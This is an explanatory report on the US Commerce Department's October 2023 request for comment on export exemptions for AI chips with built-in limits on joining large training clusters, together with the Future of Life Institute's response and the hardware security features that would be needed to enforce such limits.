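# The October 2023 US request for comment on technical limits built into exported AI chips

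## The October 2023 rule and how the public could answer it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2023 it tightened its controls on the chips companies use to train AI, chiefly to keep the most powerful ones out of China. BIS also asked the public seven questions along with the new rule. Question 2 was whether chipmakers could build limits into a chip to prevent buyers from combining it with large numbers of others to train the most capable AI models. BIS raised the possibility of exempting such chips from the controls.

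### Accelerators, clusters and keys

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, over and over. According to figures from NVIDIA (2020), its A100 accelerator can perform more than 110,000 of these steps per clock cycle.

One accelerator would take far too long to train a large model, so developers link many of them into a training cluster, a group of computers in a data centre that work on the same model together. Each chip handles part of the data or part of the model, and the chips then exchange their results so that all of them continue from the same version. If the exchange is slow, expensive chips sit idle while they wait for results.

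The speed of the exchange depends on interconnect bandwidth, the amount of data that the links between chips can carry each second. An A100 has twelve fast links to neighbouring chips, called NVLink, which together carry 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions. Up to 16 A100s can communicate at this speed inside one server, according to the datasheet from NVIDIA (2021). Data travels more slowly between servers, over an ordinary data-centre network. A 200-gigabit network adapter of the kind Nvidia recommends for the A100 carries 25 GB/s each way, or 50 GB/s in total, which is a twelfth of the NVLink figure.

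Question 2 also uses two terms from computer security. A cryptographic signature is a piece of data that a device computes from a message and a secret number called its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that device and that nobody has altered the message, but cannot forge a signature. The scheme fails if someone copies the private key out of the chip. A root of trust is the protected part of a chip that holds such keys and proves the chip's identity to other devices. BIS suggested both as a way for chips to identify which other chips they are allowed to work with.

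### The October 2022 controls

BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology whose export may require a licence. In October 2022 it added entries 3A090, which covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090, which covers the computers and assemblies containing them. Exporters now needed a licence to send either to China, and BIS would review most applications with a presumption of denial. The same rule restricted chipmaking equipment and goods destined for Chinese supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the rule by citing China's use of advanced computing in military decision-making, in designing nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and in surveilling its own citizens.

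A chip was originally covered by entry 3A090 only if it met two conditions. It had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more, not counting traffic to working memory. It also had to reach 4,800 on a measure of computing speed, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers the chip works on.

A chipmaker could therefore escape the control by slowing the links without reducing computing speed. Nvidia did this within months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it made two versions of its leading chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and the H800, by cutting the NVLink rate from 600 to 400 GB/s.

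### What the October 2023 rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its revision of the 2022 controls on 17 October 2023. BIS (2023) wrote that certain chips not covered by the 2022 controls could provide nearly the same capability for training AI models as the controlled chips. BIS also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China.

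To deal with the redesigned chips, BIS dropped interconnect bandwidth from the test altogether. The new test has two measures:

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 reflects the industry convention of counting each step as two operations. Bit length is the size in bits of the larger input to the multiplication. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the rule uses the highest resulting TPP. Applicable die area is the area of the chip's pieces of silicon, or dies, in square millimetres. It includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern advanced chips.

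| Entry | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets the criteria in any one row. The revised 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components containing a chip that reaches the 3A090.a limits.

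Nvidia gives the peak speed of its A100, for example, as 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so MacTOPS is 156 and TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. (At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, so the TPP is the same.) Nvidia also advertises 624 trillion operations at 16 bits, but only with a technique that skips zeros in the data, and BIS disregards that gain. The die measures 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. The A100 therefore meets either test for 3A090.a, though by only 4 per cent on TPP and 2 per cent on density. Slower links had kept the A800 outside the 2022 rule, but they change neither number, so they no longer helped.

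BIS used density to prevent a different evasion, in which buyers purchase more, smaller chips that together match a restricted one. A chip with a third of the A100's area and a third of its speed would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but 3A090.a would still cover it because its density would be the same 6.04. A chip with a quarter of the area and speed would have a TPP of 1,248 and would not be covered, but a buyer would need four of them, with fast links among them, to replace one A100.

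The control excludes chips in the table that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, if their TPP is below 4,800. BIS created an exception for gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and for data-centre chips in the weaker 3A090.b group. Under this exception, the exporter notifies BIS before shipping to China, and BIS has 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead without a licence. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies anywhere that are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

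Rhodium Group, a research firm, concluded in *All In* (2023) that the new rule appeared to ban the A800, the H800 and Intel's cut-down Gaudi2 for Chinese buyers. Rhodium took this as a signal to chipmakers to stop designing high-performance chips for China, because the rules would eventually cover them. Question 2 fits poorly with that reading. BIS had just stopped using bandwidth to decide which chips to control, yet in the same document it raised the possibility of exempting chips that met a much lower bandwidth limit. A chipmaker who took the question seriously would have had a reason to keep designing for the Chinese market.

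### Comments on a rule already in force

The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires a US agency to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and consider them before issuing the final text. An interim final rule takes legal effect without a prior proposal, but the agency still invites comments and may amend it later. According to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, BIS said it used this form in 2022 and 2023 because advance notice would have given buyers time to stockpile the chips and equipment it was about to restrict.

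BIS stated its legal position in the October 2023 rule, shortly after its questions to the public. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual requirements for a proposal, public participation and a delayed effective date. Their connection with military and foreign affairs independently exempts them as well. BIS therefore had no duty to act on the ideas it asked for, and someone who submitted a workable design for a limited chip had no legal claim to an exemption or even a reply.

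Comments could still have an effect. BIS had received 43 relevant comments on the October 2022 rule, sorted them into 78 topics and responded to those on AI chips in the 2023 text. Some of those commenters had objected that many exporters could not apply a catch-all phrase covering any other listed item that matched the performance of 3A090 or 4A090. BIS agreed and replaced the phrase with additions to nine named entries. That change fixed existing wording, but to act on an answer to Question 2, BIS would have had to write a new exemption and be satisfied that the technology behind it worked.

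The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 25 October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. (BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a press release from the day of the announcement, gives 16 November.) Comments were originally due by 18 December. BIS extended the deadline to 17 January 2024, twelve weeks after the rule was published, to give commenters more time and let them benefit from the briefings it was holding on the rule. The notice of the extension, the Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, became public four days before the original deadline.

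Anyone could comment through regulations.gov under docket number BIS-2022-0025. Companies could mark business secrets as confidential if they also supplied a public version, so a chipmaker may have told BIS more about costs or designs than the public version shows.

As of 18 February 2024, a month after the deadline, the Federal Register listed 41 comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rule. That count covers the whole rule, and many commenters had no interest in Question 2. The docket also includes 49 comments on the previous year's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), because BIS used the same docket number for both. Comments on the companion rule about chipmaking equipment went to a separate docket.

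### The seven questions

BIS set out its questions in section D of the rule. In substance they were:

1. What further rules should apply to cloud companies whose customers rent computing power to develop large dual-use foundation models (BIS's phrase for large general-purpose AI models with both civilian and military or other dangerous uses), and how would a cloud company recognise such a customer?
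2. What technical solutions could prevent the use of controlled chips in large numbers to train such models, so that BIS could exempt those chips from 3A090 and 4A090?
3. What signs would help a chip factory recognise that a chip it is producing falls under US export rules because of the American technology behind it?
4. How would it affect companies if they needed a licence for "deemed exports", which include sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States?
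5. How could BIS refine the limits in 3A090 to cover only chips that raise concerns for training large AI systems, and how should it define a chip that is not meant for data centres?
6. How should BIS define a company with its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and can exporters find out whether a customer is one?
7. Will the definition of a supercomputer increasingly take in ordinary commercial data centres, and how could BIS focus it on machines that support foreign governments?

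Question 2 is the only one about building limits into hardware, and BIS did little to publicize it. The agency's press release listed cloud providers, deemed exports, guidance for chip factories and the definition of key terms as subjects for comment, but not the hardware question. That question appears on the 29th of the rule's 60 pages.

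## What BIS asked for: chips that cannot join a large training cluster

In Question 2, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that if a built-in limit stopped buyers from using a chip to train large dual-use foundation models "with capabilities of concern", the chip "could then be exempted" from the controls.

BIS did not define capabilities of concern. Earlier in the rule, it had named automatic target recognition, hypersonic guidance and cyberattacks among the possible military uses of advanced models. In Question 1, it suggested identifying such models by their size or by the amount of computing or data used to train them, but it gave no figures. Anyone answering Question 2 therefore had to guess how large a training run the hardware was supposed to prevent.

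### A voluntary bargain

The limit would be optional under BIS's proposal. Chipmakers could still sell chips without it, but those chips would still need a licence for China. A chipmaker that built in the limit and convinced BIS that it worked might be able to sell a chip of any speed there without a 3A090 licence. But BIS could refuse the exemption, so a company would have to pay for the design before knowing whether it would get one.

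An exempted chip would still be subject to other export controls. When BIS excluded slower gaming chips from 3A090 in the same rule, it warned that they might need a licence under another entry. End-use controls would also remain. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023) explains that exporters need a licence for items under US jurisdiction if they know the items are meant for almost any activity involving a supercomputer in China. A seller who knew that a buyer was filling a Chinese supercomputer with exempted chips would presumably still need one.

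A limit built into the hardware appeals to BIS because it would stay with the chip and keep working through every resale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an engineering review, argues that the controls on 3A090 and 4A090 assume someone can check how buyers use the chips, notice diversion through third countries and stop buyers from pooling weaker chips. The controls themselves provide no way to do any of these things.

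Features of this kind are a type of hardware-enabled mechanism, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, defines as a mechanism built into data-centre AI hardware to serve security and governance objectives. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives as one argument for them that they reduce the need for expansive export controls, which is close to the reasoning behind Question 2. But the exemption would do little about smuggling, because chipmakers would keep selling chips without the limit in the United States and allied countries, and smugglers could still divert those.

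### BIS's example, step by step

BIS described one possible design, in which a manufacturer would tie together a group of AI accelerators, the general-purpose processors (CPUs) that send them work, and the network interface cards that connect them to other machines. BIS gave 256 accelerators as an example of a maximum group size. RAND, a research organisation, worked out a version of this design in January 2024 and calls such a group a "fixed set".

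Devices in the set would exchange data at full speed. A customer who never needed more than 256 accelerators at once would notice no difference from an ordinary cluster of that size.

Data could cross the boundary of the set at no more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Under BIS's wording, this network limit applies to the whole product or set, not to each chip. If all 256 accelerators sent data out at once, each would get about 4 megabytes per second, roughly the speed of a home broadband line. A single 200-gigabit network adapter carries 25 times the set's limit in each direction.

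The devices also need a way to tell which other devices belong to their set. BIS suggested cryptographic signatures for this, but left the details open. Usually, one device sends the other a fresh random number, and the other signs it with its private key. The first device then checks the signature against a stored list of its set's public keys. Using a fresh number each time prevents a device outside the set from recording an old signature and replaying it. If the check succeeds, the two devices open a fast link. If it fails, they treat each other as outside the set.

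Signatures only establish which devices belong to the set. Some other circuit or piece of firmware has to measure the data going to devices outside the set and slow it down, and BIS did not say where that would be located. The example probably includes CPUs and network cards because accelerators normally reach the wider network through them, and if the limit did not apply to them, an owner could use them to relay data between two sets at full speed.

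BIS wanted each device to hold its private key in a tamperproof root of trust. An attacker who copied a key from one chip in each of two sets could build a bridge that both sets accepted as a member, bypassing the 1 GB/s limit between them. If every chip had its own key, the attacker would have to steal another for each additional set, but a single theft would be enough for all sets if the manufacturer gave every chip the same key.

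BIS also did not say who would decide which chips belong to a set, or when. Chipmakers sell many accelerators to other companies that assemble the servers, so the pairing might have to happen outside the chipmaker's factory. A customer who has paid for 256 chips will also expect to replace any that fail. Replacement requires a procedure for adding a new chip to the set, and an attacker would try to imitate that procedure.

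### Why one direction may be enough

BIS gave no reason for accepting a cap on only incoming or only outgoing data, but the way clusters train a model suggests one. When several sets divide the training data between them, they have to exchange their adjustments to the model before the next step. A cap on outgoing data alone would make the other sets wait, and a cap on incoming data alone would delay the capped set itself. Dividing the model between sets instead of the data does not avoid the problem, since intermediate results have to go forward through the model and corrections have to come back.

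OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. At two bytes each, one adjustment to every parameter comes to 350 gigabytes, which would take almost six minutes to leave a set at 1 GB/s. The same transfer takes 14 seconds over a single 25 GB/s adapter, and a normal cluster has many adapters working in parallel. These figures assume that the sets exchange all the adjustments at every training step. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that newer training methods, which exchange far less data, will rapidly make fixed sets less effective.

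Capping data in only one direction would make the chips more useful to legitimate customers. If only outgoing data were capped, for example, a customer could still load a large video collection at full speed. For text, a cap on incoming data would matter little because the files are much smaller. GPT-3's training text was 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, and at two bytes per token all of it could enter a set of chips in ten minutes at 1 GB/s.

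The network limit would barely affect inference, or running a finished model. Text questions and answers take up very little bandwidth, and a buyer with a hundred sets could run a separate copy of a model on each. BIS asked only about training, yet two of the reasons it had given for the controls, target recognition and cyberattacks, are uses of a trained model. An exemption on these terms would have let China buy any number of fast chips for inference, so long as the models came from somewhere else or fitted within one set.

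### Where the figure of 256 comes from

BIS did not explain the number, but it matches the largest high-speed group that Nvidia had announced. NVIDIA (2023) presented the DGX GH200 in May, five months before the rule. The system uses NVLink to join 256 "superchips", each a CPU and an accelerator in one package, so that they perform as a single processor. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced*, Nvidia had also said that an external switch could connect at most 256 of its H100 accelerators, or 32 servers of eight.

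Most customers bought H100s in servers where NVLink joined eight chips and an ordinary data-centre network connected the servers. The 256-chip version of the H100 system seems never to have gone on general sale. Two years after the request, slides from NVIDIA's *NVLink Fusion* (2025) showed a group of 72 accelerators, each with 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The figure of 256 was therefore generous, but it did not require NVLink throughout. As BIS described the set, 32 ordinary H100 servers connected by a fast network could also qualify, provided that their network cards stayed within the limit at the boundary.

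### What one set could train

The capacity of a single set depends on the speed of its chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but no training run reaches that peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The share of the peak that a run reaches is called utilisation, and 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption for the period. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) reports 34 per cent for H100s training a model of GPT-3's size in January 2024 and 54 per cent that December, with better software on the same hardware.

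256 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 1.02 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

1.02 × 10¹⁷ × 7.8 million seconds (90 days) ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out the adjustments. For comparison with real models, the table applies this rule to the sizes developers published for some well-known models of the time.

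| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Time on one set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 36 days |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 66 days |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta, 2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 95 days |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 months |
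| Falcon 180B (Technology Innovation Institute, 2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 14 months |

One set could therefore have trained GPT-3 in about five weeks, and the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta had released for download three months before the rule, in a little over three months. Training PaLM would have taken longer but was still feasible. Training GPT-4 would have been impractical, because one set would have needed about six years to perform the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that outsiders estimate it took. OpenAI has not published the actual figure.

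Thirteen days after BIS released the rule, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included the kind of threshold BIS had left out. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A set of 256 H100s would need about 31 years to perform that many. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, which the same set would pass in 11 days. A limit of 256 chips therefore offers almost no protection against a specialised model that could help someone design a pathogen.

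The 31-year estimate also depends on the number format and the chip. H100s work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and SemiAnalysis reports 39.5 per cent utilisation with them at the end of 2024, which would cut the time to about 16 years. BIS's example limits the number of accelerators but not their speed. If BIS had exempted every chip with a suitable network limit, each faster generation would have increased what one set could train, and BIS would have had to lower the number of accelerators allowed in a set to keep training under the same ceiling.

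### The evidence BIS wanted

BIS asked for specific proposals that would be "difficult to circumvent". It also asked how long and how much money it would take to bring them to market, and how much demand there would be for the resulting chips. It invited other hardware-based ways to limit the training of large models, so commenters could also propose schemes that don't rely on a fixed set of chips.

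The control list already contained a similar rule. Entry 4A003 covers certain assemblies designed to combine processors into a more powerful computer, but it excludes an assembly specially designed for a product whose largest configuration stays below the limit. An exporter can establish this from the product's design. The limit described in question 2 would have to meet a much harder test, because the owner of the chips may be trying to defeat it, can take the hardware apart, and may have a government's help and several years to work on it.

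In its example, BIS called for a "tamperproof" root of trust, which is a higher standard than "difficult to circumvent". *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) defends a standard closer to the second for offline licensing, a different scheme in which a chip works fully only while it holds a valid, renewable licence. It concludes that a firmware update might add such a scheme to chips with common security features within a year. The result would not be fully secure, but it could make workarounds unreliable or very expensive.

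That is a good argument for adding a mechanism to chips that a company would sell anyway, since a failure then leaves things as they were. It is weaker when the mechanism is the reason for allowing the sale, and the mechanism then needs to be more secure. If BIS exempted a chip and Chinese engineers broke the limit two years later, they would have thousands of unrestricted accelerators that the United States could not take back.

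The questions about time and cost were mainly for chipmakers, because only they knew what they could change in a design already under way. They can update firmware on existing chips quickly, but a new root of trust or a meter in the silicon has to wait for a later generation, and the controls might have changed again by then. The most obvious customers for the limited chips were universities and companies that train smaller models. A Chinese company hoping to match GPT-4 would have had little use for a set of these chips that needed six years to train such a model, although it might have bought many of them for inference.

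### Question 5: changing the definition instead of the chip

BIS offered another way to release some chips from the controls. In Question 5 it asked for narrower technical limits in 3A090 and a more specific definition of chips "not designed or marketed" for data centres. The phrase comes from Note 2 to the entry, which contains the exclusion for gaming chips and others of this kind with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800. BIS added the note so that its expanded limits would not catch more and more of these chips over time. (Where it explains the note, BIS sends readers to "question 6" for comments on it. That question is about company headquarters.)

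A change under Question 5 would require no new hardware. BIS would revise the numbers or wording of 3A090, and exporters would check the datasheets of existing chips against the new rule. The two approaches would also suit different products. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, and companies use it to train the largest models. No sensible refinement of 3A090 would exempt it, so it would need a built-in limit of the kind in Question 2. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, just above the threshold, and a better definition of a gaming chip might exempt it without any change to the card.

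Gibson Dunn conflated Questions 2 and 5 in a note to clients. The firm wrote that BIS wanted technical parameters to distinguish chips more commonly used for small- or medium-scale training from those used for large models. Sorting chips by parameters is the subject of Question 5, and the words "small or medium scale" come from Question 2. A client who read only this summary would not have learned that BIS was asking for new hardware designs.

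Note 2 is also easy to exploit because it depends partly on how a company advertises a chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

A purely technical definition is also difficult because large-scale training differs from small-scale training mostly in the number of chips, and the same H100 is good at both. Datasheet specifications can distinguish the two only through features that matter when many chips work together, chiefly the speed of their links. BIS had limited link speed in 2022, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which stayed under the limit. A far lower limit on every link would be harder to get around, but it would also slow down a cluster of eight or sixteen chips. The fixed set in Question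 2 avoids this slowdown by allowing fast links within a chip's own group, which requires the signatures and protected keys.

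## The Future of Life Institute's case for limits in hardware

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, enthusiastically answered yes to Question 2. FLI is best known for a 2023 open letter urging developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, but its comment to BIS appeals partly to the commercial interests of American chipmakers. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *FLI Response to BIS*, wrote that limits built into chips would be easier to enforce than sales bans and less damaging to trade. They also thought chipmakers could build them cheaply from security features already in existing chips.

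The comment's introduction recommends a pilot programme, but Chaudhry and Klein don't say which chips it would involve, who would run it or how long it would last. They also don't give the estimates of cost, time to market and demand that BIS had requested.

FLI's published copy is dated 21 February 2024, five weeks after the deadline. FLI's filing date is unknown, and the comment may well have been on time. The Center for AI Policy, for example, sent its *Comment on the Revised 2023 AI Hardware Export Controls* (2024) to BIS in January but put it online on 20 February.

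### Enforcement and smuggling

Chaudhry and Klein argued that the broader an export ban is, the more gaps its enforcement will have. A black market in AI chips already existed, and they expected it to grow as BIS restricted more products. They considered limits built into the hardware less exposed to this problem.

The Future of Life Institute was right about the smuggling. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published nine days before the comment deadline, also reported that smuggling was under way and could grow significantly. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, which responded to a later BIS rule, still listed illegal re-exports of AI chips among the enforcement problems to solve.

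Whether hardware limits would help depends on how many chips have them, and a voluntary exemption would leave smugglers plenty of chips without limits. If every advanced chip had them, smugglers could find unrestricted chips only in older stock, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns grows with every delay. FLI's point about smuggling is therefore a much better argument for a mandate than for the exemption BIS had proposed.

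Someone who finds a flaw in a hardware limit may be able to unlock every chip of the same design, whereas smugglers evading a sales ban have to get each chip across a border. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) favours chips that disable themselves after crossing an unauthorised border. It expects such features only to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver, and would keep export controls alongside them. FLI also expected to rely heavily on export restrictions at first, with hardware eventually doing most of the enforcement.

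### Uses instead of countries

FLI argues on economic grounds that export controls confuse the "actor" with the "application". A ban on sales to China blocks harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Chaudhry and Klein thought allowing the harmless ones would bring in revenue for American firms, help the United States keep its technological lead and ease tensions with China. CNAS made a similar case, adding that far-reaching controls might lead manufacturers to remove American technology from their supply chains.

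The example in FLI's comment does not fit the argument well. Chaudhry and Klein suggest relaxing restrictions for "demonstrably low-risk customers in China", but BIS can already judge a customer's risk when it reviews a licence application.

A network limit does not distinguish between uses either, because it slows down all large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a slowdown by a factor of 100 as an example of the goal. A Chinese military laboratory could still train a target-recognition model that fitted within one set of chips, while a company could not train a large, harmless translation model.

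Size is a good substitute for use only if the danger comes mainly from very large training runs. But elsewhere in the same comment, Chaudhry and Klein pointed out that better algorithms can make a model more dangerous without increasing its size or computing budget, and that a small amount of dangerous training data may matter more than a large amount of ordinary text. Anyone can also adapt a freely downloadable model with relatively little computing. They therefore asked for explicit authority to change BIS's thresholds over time, and expected most changes to be downward. Changing a threshold is easy in a regulation but hard in a chip that a customer already owns, unless the manufacturer can force the customer to install new firmware.

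The trade argument is stronger in a more modest form. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments could sell network-limited chips to countries where they would not allow normal ones. This would allow some trade where there is now none, even if the chip cannot distinguish good uses from bad. Buyers outside China might also welcome the hardware. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the United States has restricted sales to several countries mainly because it fears that Chinese companies will get access to the chips there. Many customers in those countries would like a way to prove they are complying, and they would have less reason to attack the mechanism than buyers it was meant to restrict.

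### Security features that chips already have

Chaudhry and Klein based their claim about cost on two kinds of security hardware. A trusted platform module (TPM) generates random numbers and stores encryption keys, and they wrote that Nvidia's A100 and H100 and Google's TPU accelerators all have some form of it. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter, and they said the H100 has one too. Since such hardware already stops iPhone owners from installing unauthorised software, they concluded that using it to govern AI chips "would not impose serious costs" on chipmakers, even for chips in production or in stock.

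FLI's later work describes TPMs differently. Aguirre and Millet (2024) write in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that most servers have a TPM on the motherboard. A TPM there can record what software the server started, but it cannot control an accelerator that the owner moves to another server.

The enclave is a newer feature. According to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), the H100's generation of graphics processors was the first to support one, so the older A100 lacks it. Nvidia built it to protect customers who rent computers from someone else. According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), the software managing a shared server could otherwise leak data passing between the CPU and the accelerator. With the protection on, the chip encrypts that data, accepts only verified firmware and can prove its state to a remote party, a process called attestation.

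These features would help enforce a network limit, but none of them is itself such a limit. The table compares them with what BIS's example would require.

| Existing feature | What it does now | What a network limit would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Accepts only verified firmware | Firmware that contains the limit, and a way to stop owners from keeping an older version |
| Attestation | Proves the chip's identity and state | A protected list of the chips in the set, and a rule for slowing traffic to all others |
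| Confidential computing | Keeps a user's data secret | Enforcement that continues when the owner turns this mode off |
| Performance counters | Measure traffic on the chip's links | Protection from the owner, and a circuit that acts on the measurements |

The counters come closest to the meter that BIS's example requires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the H100 already tracks data on its NVLink connections and its link to the CPU. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so the review rates them as the weakest basis for controlling a hostile owner.

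CNAS examined much the same hardware as FLI but was more cautious. It agreed that leading chips had many of the necessary features, but found that manufacturers do not typically design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close the gaps. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still describes enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals that engineers could not yet build from.

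Outsiders would also have trouble checking the result. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct how Nvidia's confidential computing works because the system is proprietary and highly complex. They also reported security findings to Nvidia.

FLI was probably right that the extra silicon would be cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design for metering a chip's use with 10,000 small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Most of the cost would come from designing and testing the mechanism. A manufacturer can change only the firmware of chips already in stock, not their circuits.

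The privacy claim is plausible for a simple network limit. A chip can count the bytes leaving a set of chips without reading them or reporting to anyone, although foreign buyers might not believe it does nothing more. The claim is harder to defend for the more ambitious schemes in FLI's comment, which involve monitoring.

### The demonstration with Mithril Security

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) worked with Mithril Security, a startup that makes software for secure enclaves, to show that hardware could enforce rules on an untrusted user. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presented the result seven weeks before BIS's deadline. In its scenario, an "AI custodian" owns a powerful model that an "AI borrower" wants to run on its own premises. The custodian does not trust the borrower with the model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to copy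 it. FLI imagined the United States leasing advanced models to allies in this way.

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* explains the steps. The custodian supplies a server whose enclave contains the control software but no model. When the server starts, the enclave proves to the custodian that it is running the right code and that the hardware is isolating its memory. The enclave and the custodian then establish an encryption key that the borrower cannot extract, and the custodian sends the model.

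Before answering each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server whether the borrower has any allowance left. This gives the custodian a reliable count of the borrower's queries. The custodian can also stop the enclave from answering any more queries by shutting down the server.

The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a small medical model, on an Intel Xeon, a general-purpose processor, and used no AI accelerator. Chaudhry and Klein acknowledged that it was not necessarily ready for use, because of the Intel chips' performance and because some attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures. They expected a variant to work on graphics processors. The demonstration's software was based on an earlier Mithril product, BlindAI, which Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi had audited for the security firm Quarkslab. The auditors found seven minor weaknesses and one low-severity flaw,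 which let an attacker overload the memory by sending several models. Mithril has since stopped maintaining BlindAI.

The demonstration is weak evidence for Question 2. It included no training and no cluster, and it did not limit traffic between chips. The custodian also releases the weights only to an intact enclave, so a borrower who bypasses the enclave gets no model. A chipmaker lacks this control, since a buyer who bypasses a network limit gets a faster cluster. To gain similar control, the chipmaker would have to make the chip itself depend on outside permission, as in offline licensing.

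FLI and Mithril's next project dealt more directly with training. Aguirre and Millet used TPMs to produce a certificate linking a finished model to the code and data that went into it. Their tool, AICert, worked with graphics processors, but only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and only for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. No third party had audited it. It also depends on the developer's cooperation and would not stop a developer from training in secret. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* noted that AICert was still under development in August 2025 and advised against using it in production.

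### Remote approval, metered training and mandatory enclaves

FLI also proposed controls that differ from BIS's fixed set. In one, chips that detected they were in a cluster of a certain size or connection speed would need remote approval to work together. A customer could then build a cluster of any size with permission, whereas BIS's example has a hard ceiling. But the chips would have to detect the cluster reliably, and an owner could try to make one large cluster look like many small ones, so the hardware would still have to measure traffic between groups.

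In another scheme, an authority would allocate the computing needed for large training runs. For instance, it might grant a developer 10²⁴ operations, divided equally among 1,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, each chip would use up its share in about 29 days and then need a new grant. Unlike a network limit, this scheme would still work if developers learned to train over slow connections. However, counting operations cannot by itself distinguish training from running a finished model. Chaudhry and Klein would add a training monitor, with compulsory licences for runs above a threshold cluster size. They also suggested that regulation could require "cluster limiting in all GPUs".

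The Future of Life Institute formally recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security consider requiring secure enclaves on advanced chips, arguing that trusted platform modules alone are less robust. It also recommended that the bureau support chipmakers and outside experts in auditing, testing and improving the security of this hardware.

Requiring enclaves goes well beyond the voluntary exemption in Question 2. A chipmaker would have to include the hardware even if it had no interest in selling to China. The requirement might also apply to chips sold inside the United States, where BIS would probably need legal authority beyond its export rules. Someone would also have to write the rules for an enclave to enforce before it could restrict anything.

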